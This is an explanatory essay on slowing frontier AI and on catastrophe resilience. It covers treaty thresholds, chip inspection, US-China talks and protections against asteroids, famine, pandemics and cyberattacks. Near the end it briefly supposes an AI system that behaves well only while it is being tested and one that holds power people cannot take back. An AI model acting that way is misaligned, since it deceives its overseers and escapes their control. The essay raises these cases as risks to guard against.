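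In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone who owned advanced AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in registered facilities. The ban's threshold is about a twentieth of the computing that researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so no company could lawfully train a new frontier model. People could keep using existing ones. Members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would let developers do more with the computing still allowed. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions" against any country building superintelligence, even one that had not joined.

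The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, is far shorter. Its signatories, eventually more than 100,000 people including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. They did not specify who would judge either condition or how to enforce the ban. That vagueness made it easy for people with very different politics to sign. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

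Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that bound everyone, including China. If his real objection is fear of China, a verified treaty would answer it. If he expects companies to make AI safe at a moderate pace, or thinks the benefits are too valuable to postpone, he would oppose even a perfect treaty. Amodei gives all three reasons without ranking them.

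### When restraint is stable and when it is a race

Whether two rival countries can hold back depends on what each gains by racing and how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a country gets 10 if it is level with its rival, 16 if it is the sole leader and 4 if it is left behind. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. The table shows each value multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. In the middle column, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do. In the last column, these chances are 50% and 75%.

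| Choices | Payoffs to A and B, lower danger | Payoffs to A and B, higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 14.4, 3.6 | 8, 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 3.6, 14.4 | 2, 8 |
| Both race | 8, 8 | 2.5, 2.5 |

At the lower level of danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 8 each instead of the 10 they would get if both held back. At the higher level, a country that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too, since that gives it 10 and racing gives it 8, so mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects the other to race still does slightly better by racing, so mistrust alone can start a race that both expect to end badly.

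The switch comes where racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, or

16 × (1 − p) = 10

where p is the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. Solving this gives 37.5%, far higher than most published estimates of the danger from AI. If leading were worth only 11, the figure would be 9%. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore do as much for restraint as better evidence of the danger.

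Inspections help too. Suppose the danger is low, but inspectors catch a country that cheats on an agreement with probability q, after which both countries race. Cheating is then worth 14.4 × (1 − q) + 8q, which falls below 10 once q exceeds about 69%. So inspectors have to catch most cheating, though not all of it, and early enough for the other side to respond.

All the numbers in the table are invented, and a government contains many people with different beliefs. Leaders' beliefs about the danger also matter in the table, whether or not they are right. Trump rejected Amodei's call in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins", as the blogger Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A leader who thinks that way sees a very large benefit in leading and little danger in trying to.

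Rivals might also slow each other down without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage projects that get too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate this as carrying a lower risk of loss of control than an unregulated race, but as likely to cause wars. This approach also requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to see the project and damage it.

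### Checking chips, data centres and research

Inspectors would start with chips, because large training runs need many of them. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations that lasts 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 chips and, with cooling, some 40 megawatts of electricity. That is enough for tens of thousands of homes, so the site would be hard to hide from satellites or its electricity supplier.

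A run at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations needs only about 290 chips for the same 100 days, and those chips would fit in an ordinary building. A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to check, which is why the draft treaty has a tight rule on chip ownership. Someone with 16 unregistered chips would need about five years to reach that limit.

A full inspection would involve several steps:

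1. Manufacturers record every advanced chip they make and who buys it. Only a few factories can make the best ones, most of them in Taiwan.
2. Owners register the data centres where the chips are, and inspectors count them there.
3. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of what it is computing.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that the snapshots match the training the owner has declared.

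The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this kind in 2023. Random checks can detect even small violations. If a company uses 1% of its chips for secret training, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of missing all of them. This works only if the snapshots are genuine and the chips are on the register.

Chips already sold without records and China's growing production both leave gaps in chip tracking. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip have fallen as the country tries to build its own supply, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks its chipmakers are many years behind. Tracking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because companies rent computing power across borders. For this reason, the US Commerce Department restricted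 Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in November.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than counting. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies had invited these evaluators. A government would be far more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival country, so the equipment would have to show how much training had taken place without revealing the model.

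Research on better methods is the hardest activity to verify, because two people with a whiteboard and a few chips may be able to do it. Yet a treaty that ignored it would weaken every year. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today would need only 10<sup>24</sup> in four years, and a fixed limit on computation would no longer stop it.

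### Comparison with nuclear inspections

People who want an international inspectorate for AI usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Founded in 1957, it checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Inspectors seal containers, install cameras and compare each country's records with what they find. If a country breaks its obligations, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

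Ho and colleagues describe four possible bodies, only one of which resembles the IAEA:

| Proposed body | Main job | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps check compliance | IAEA, or the UN's aviation agency |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines |
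| AI Safety Project | Do safety research with shared computers and models | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

Rival powers supported IAEA inspections during the Cold War, which is an encouraging precedent for an AI agency, but the inspections mainly covered other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has required most of these inspections since it took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because they have the most advanced developers.

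The materials differ as well. A power station has no use for a plutonium bomb, whereas the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software. Plutonium is difficult to make and move, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours. Inspectors also need to know what to look for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure changes little from decade to decade. An AI agency would have to keep revising its equivalent threshold, and Ho and colleagues doubt that its standards could keep up.

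Even the IAEA has not always detected or stopped nuclear weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi programme that routine checks had missed, and countries then negotiated a protocol giving the agency wider powers. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The agency was also founded nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed today would open in late 2030.

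### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China at first refused to discuss limits on AI, but have since promised some without saying what they are. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By then, officials from the two countries had held a first round of talks on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Within two days both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

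Bessent said on 10 November that the talks should also cover how each side tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Xi said the countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

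Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither has explained how anyone would check it. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

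None of this slows AI development. An incident channel could usefully shorten the time it takes to detect and assess a danger, but during the same trip Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He may move closer to accepting joint guardrails when he and Xi meet again, as expected, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Events so far have supported the judgement in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026), made before the September summit, that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

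The UN has set up a body similar to the first one on Ho and colleagues' list. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but is not allowed to prescribe policy. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues for a UN-centred system and criticises countries seeking an advantage through export controls for leaving less room for cooperation. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the report, and this criticism matches China's official position, though it may still be correct.

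### Objections to slowing down

If AI would save lives, delaying it means more people die. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points would save more lives than it lost.

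The result is much less favourable to a long halt. Barnett and Scher think it might take decades to learn how to proceed safely. On the same extreme assumption, a 30-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 22 percentage points to be justified. Counting future generations, or assuming that AI cures fewer diseases, would make a long halt easier to justify. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can reasonably accept a short pause and reject a long one.

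A second disadvantage of slowing down first is the risk of losing a lead over competitors. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reports. The extra year or two he wants would use up that lead if China kept going at full speed. He therefore combines the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own.

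But the export controls that would allow the United States to slow down also make China suspicious of a slowdown. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Beijing also objected to the November rule on remote access. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but they would then give up their protection against a country that cheats.

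Rivalry between companies creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If customers switch to Google, other companies will be less willing to follow Anthropic's example, which is a good reason to prefer a law that binds every company.

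Progress might also jump when a pause ends. If companies are barred from training larger models but keep buying chips, and their stock doubles each year, after two years they could start a training run four times as large as any before the pause. Better methods discovered during the pause would add to the jump. Institutions could face several years of progress in a few months, which is the situation the pause was supposed to prevent. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in small steps or by restricting chip production as well. Even after the jump, AI would probably be no further along than it would have been without the pause, so people would still have had two more years to work on safety.

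Some critics think the rules would mainly benefit the companies proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that leading companies with plenty of lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

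Amodei's outline partly addresses this concern. It would apply only to frontier companies, leave states free to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Newcomers would face the rules only on reaching the frontier, but that is where challengers want to be, and companies that got there before the law took effect would have had an easier time. Independent regulators with their own technical staff could limit this advantage. A proposal can be sound even if its author would profit from it, so a better test is whether people with nothing to gain would support the same rules.

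### The authority needed to enforce a ban

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. This lack of control over officials becomes more serious as a ban becomes more complete. Bostrom examined the general problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and people could not put it back.

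Bostrom's main example imagines slightly different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to do it, and cities could not survive. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always misuse a dangerous tool. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

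Bostrom considers restricting the dangerous invention, but a single defector could defeat the restriction. He also considers reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction, but halving that number hardly helps if one person is enough. That leaves very effective policing and very effective global government. To illustrate the policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials respond within minutes to suspicious behaviour. He presents this as a possibility to consider, and warns that the same system could make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

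Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, and defences have often improved along with weapons. How intrusive a ban must be also depends on how many people could make the dangerous technology. As long as a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres and leave everyone else alone. If the number of chips fell tenfold every two years, in line with the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, a model that needs 30,000 today would need 300 in four years and three in eight. A ban first enforced by inspecting large companies would then require inspecting people's homes.

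MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes AI training cheaper. If the ban worked, officials could keep their attention on data centres. But enforcing it would mean policing what scientists study and publish, which few democracies do except to protect military secrets. Barnett and Scher rate their preferred halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in a bad regime.

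Governments could limit that risk by giving inspectors authority only over large computing sites and by requiring several rival states to approve any use of force. Divided authority protects against tyranny because any party can refuse, which also makes it slow. Temporary orders that a court can reverse would keep some of the speed, but they would do little against a developer who needs only three chips.

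## Limiting the damage when the response comes late

Even if a developer evades every inspector, how much harm follows depends partly on preparations unrelated to inspection, such as whether hospitals keep backups and whether countries can produce food without normal harvests.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. The paper counts deflecting an asteroid as prevention because it defines response as beginning only after some damage has occurred.

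A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so

chance of extinction = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response then fails too, and e the chance that resilience fails after both. If these are 10%, 50% and 20%, the result is 1%.

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result. Cutting the failure rate of prevention by five percentage points, from 10% to 5%, therefore halves the risk, while the same cut for response, from 50% to 45%, lowers it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the first improvements to each are the cheapest. A very large asteroid is an exception because it would cause global damage almost as soon as it hit, so money would do more good spent on deflection or food than on response.

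The 1% is correct only if the 50% and the 20% are the chances that those layers fail when the earlier ones have already failed. Multiplying separate estimates for each layer assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose that part of each figure comes from one shared cause, a 5% chance of a world war that would disable all three layers. The individual failure rates are still 10%, 50% and 20%, but all three layers now fail together about 5.4% of the time. The correct numbers to multiply would be 10%, 74% and 73%.

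Shared causes have made safeguards fail in real accidents. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted flights to Tenerife, and the parked planes blocked the route that normally kept taxiing aircraft off the runway. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a nuclear bomb that fell from an aircraft. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up disabled two more.

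AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if they were independent, and in one case in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compare seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively conclude that many share weaknesses, such as a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that could defeat several at once. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't establish where the real figure lies between those extremes.

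### Asteroids: windows, evacuation and food

Teaching people to stay away from windows after a bright flash in the sky costs almost nothing and can prevent injuries even when an asteroid arrives undetected. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk in Russia. About 1,500 people sought medical help, mostly for cuts from broken glass, because many had gone to the window to look at the flash and the blast arrived more than a minute later. One teacher told her 44 pupils to get under their desks, and none of them was cut.

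With days or years of warning, people can evacuate, but evacuating is itself dangerous. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, roughly 3 million people fled and about 100 of them, or 1 in 30,000, died in the process. If an asteroid would kill one in ten of the people in its blast zone, an evacuation that dangerous would still save lives on average whenever the chance of an impact there exceeded 1 in 3,000. This estimate ignores lost homes and wages, but a planned evacuation should also be safer than a rush from a hurricane.

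An asteroid several kilometres wide could fill the upper atmosphere with dust and soot and dim the sun for years, and nobody could escape these effects by evacuating. World food stocks would last about six months, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025).

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled the loss of sunlight after an all-out nuclear war, which would leave cropland about 16°C colder by the end of the second year. They calculated what share of the population could get 2,100 calories a day in the worst month. If countries stopped trading food and changed nothing else, the answer was 15%. Other choices gave much better results:

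| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, rationing, and crops for people before animals and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| The same, plus resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Feeding crops to people directly helps a great deal because even chickens need about eight calories of feed to produce one calorie of food. Resilient foods, which people can produce in the cold and dark, include hardy crops, seaweed, sugar from wood fibre and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Trade and resilient foods each add about 17 or 18 percentage points alone, but 58 together, because countries that can't produce enough food can import the resilient foods.

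*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimates that farmers could produce seaweed in quantity after about six months and that bacterial protein would take about a year. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that it would take 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet the whole world's protein needs with bacterial protein, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. Because of these delays, people would have to ration from the start to make food stocks last.

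These are best-case figures. Rivers and colleagues assume that $30 million to $300 million is spent on preparation, and they leave out continued fighting, failed banks and lost trade in fertiliser. Reaching 109% also requires governments to keep selling one another food after a nuclear war, and the war could easily end that trade. Trade may have a better chance after an asteroid impact, because governments would not have been attacking each other, but they have restricted food exports in much smaller crises.

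Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally*, estimate that preparing alternate foods would cost no more than $400 per life saved. They also estimate that each day of delay adds between 100 and 40,000 expected deaths, a range so wide that the figure is little more than a guess. Denkenberger helped write the studies by Rivers and by García Martínez and belongs to a group that promotes these foods, so an estimate by outsiders would be valuable. The case for preparing also depends mostly on the risk of nuclear war, for which Rivers and colleagues cite yearly odds of about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano and 1 in a million for a large enough asteroid.

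### Outbreaks: air, masks and vaccines

Cleaner indoor air works against an airborne germ before anyone has noticed it, so it has no response time at all. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps all reduce the amount of live virus that people inhale. In a standard model,

chance of infection = 1 − e<sup>−D</sup>

where D is the dose, which halves when the supply of clean air doubles. If an afternoon in a classroom carries a 20% risk, doubling the clean air cuts it to about 11%, and quadrupling it to about 5%.

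Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 infections in more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. Students in the best-ventilated rooms were about 80% less likely to catch the virus there than students in rooms ventilated only by windows. The schools chose whether to install ventilation, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Whether better air stops an epidemic depends on how contagious the disease is. If half of all infections happen in buildings with improved air, and the improvement prevents half of those, transmission falls by a quarter. An epidemic in which each patient infects 1.3 others would then die out, but one in which each patient infects 3 would keep growing, though more slowly. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so better air would have done little in Congo in 2026, where health workers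 needed gloves, gowns and training.

The best trial of masks outside hospitals took place in Bangladesh. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) randomly chose about half of 600 villages to receive free masks and encouragement to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9%, or 11% in villages that got surgical masks. The effect was modest, but more than half of the people in the villages given masks still weren't wearing them properly. Tight-fitting respirators filter much better. At $30 each, reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost about $300 million, and would let those workers keep water, power and food supplies running in a pandemic much worse than COVID-19.

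Cleaner air and masks can reduce infections during the months before a vaccine exists. Vaccine platforms, the adaptable production methods behind the quickly developed COVID-19 vaccines, help later in an outbreak. Watson and colleagues estimated that those vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use, counting only officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

### AI-enabled attacks: repairs, backups and manual control

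Finding software flaws is becoming cheap. In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA finished in 2025, teams' AI systems found 54 deliberately planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Installing repairs is often slower than making them. Microsoft published the repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack hit Britain's health service.

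AI repair is also a weaker safeguard if the same kind of AI wrote the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models build, defend and test a program, they tend to miss the same flaws. It cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A company that uses one family of models for all three jobs may overestimate its protection, because the three layers together provide little more than one would.

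Backups can limit the damage when repairs come late, provided the same event doesn't destroy them too. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk. The company kept about 150 copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, but they were connected to one another and the attack destroyed all except one. That copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and its chairman said it handled about 80% of its normal volume in the meantime, mostly by hand. The attack still cost it up to $300 million. Deliberately keeping a copy offline would have cost little compared with the losses Maersk risked without one.

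Manual control helped in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. This works only where the equipment still has manual switches and staff know how to use them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise against keeping the plan for a power failure only on a computer.

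Losing such systems worldwide would also threaten the food supply. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that yields of the main staple crops would fall by 35% to 48% without industrial supplies such as fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. They list coordinated cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic among the possible causes of such a loss, so plans for feeding people after an asteroid impact could also be useful after an AI-enabled attack.

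### Resilience as the centre of AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, want governments to build their AI policy around resilience. They sort the measures into four groups:

1. Protecting what society depends on, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building knowledge, through research on risks, technical staff in government and openness by developers.
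3. Preparing defences, including early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
4. Spreading AI widely, through competition, freely available models and several regulators in place of one.

They argue that experts will not agree on how dangerous AI is and that nobody has a sound basis for calculating the odds, so governments should prefer measures that help no matter who turns out to be right. They think the first three groups do this. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which disputes their forecast, calls their view of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct.

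Resilience also doesn't require a central authority. If a government's only protection is to limit who can have powerful AI, one stolen model or one cheaper training method can defeat that protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where an attacker has to act. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests from anyone. A hospital with tested backups is safer even if no other hospital has them, so it doesn't have to wait for countries to ratify a treaty.

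But many more people have to act. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little so far and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That leaves taxpayers and possible victims to pay, which is hard to defend when the companies create the danger. The essay doesn't estimate the total cost.

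### Adversaries that adapt and losses that last

Resilience works best against a danger that does not respond to it. Suppose a plague has an independent 80% chance of reaching each of 20 isolated refuges. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%. An enemy that wanted no survivors, and could keep searching until it found every refuge, could bring that chance close to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk, and point out that such an enemy could anticipate people's plans for survival. Human criminals already do this on a small scale. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells security software, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to damage their backups.

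No refuge is safe from everything. *No Place to Hide?* reviewed studies of nuclear war, asteroids, cyberattacks, pandemics and other threats, and found that Australia did well against the widest range of these dangers but would still need trade and foreign cooperation.

Recovery also requires survivors who are free to act, so backups don't help after extinction or if AI systems hold power that people can't take back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations would not give an AI system such power until it had proved itself in less important work, and that defenders can inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception. The first safeguard is weak against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. The second depends on inspection methods that researchers have not yet made reliable.

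They acknowledge a further problem with their fourth group of measures. Releasing powerful models freely helps defenders if AI stays an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would come too late for models people had already downloaded. The other three groups are much easier to reverse, so they are easier to support under uncertainty.

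Resilience may still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. The review *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources and better institutions when it faces a worse one. This is a good reason to fund resilience alongside prevention, but not instead of it.

### Building protection before danger

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, in which governments and funders would try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection came first. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 14, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each of the four years between. The total risk is about 8%. If the defence arrives three years sooner, or the dangerous technology three years later, the risk falls to 2%.

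The main difficulty is that many technologies can both reduce and increase risk. Sagan and Ostro warned that a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth might also deflect one towards it. Training AI models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models less likely to produce harmful answers, but Dung and Mai note that it also makes them more useful, which helps companies sell them. A program that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

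Some protective technologies, such as clean air, respirators and offline backups, are of little use to attackers, so funders can speed them up with little worry. For the rest, who gets access first may matter more than which technology is invented first. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders have long benefited from powerful programs that find software flaws, partly because they know their own systems better than attackers do. They accept that briefly holding back a new model could give defenders time to prepare, but say that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A head start of a few months is enough for a company that installs security fixes within days, but not for a hospital that takes a year.
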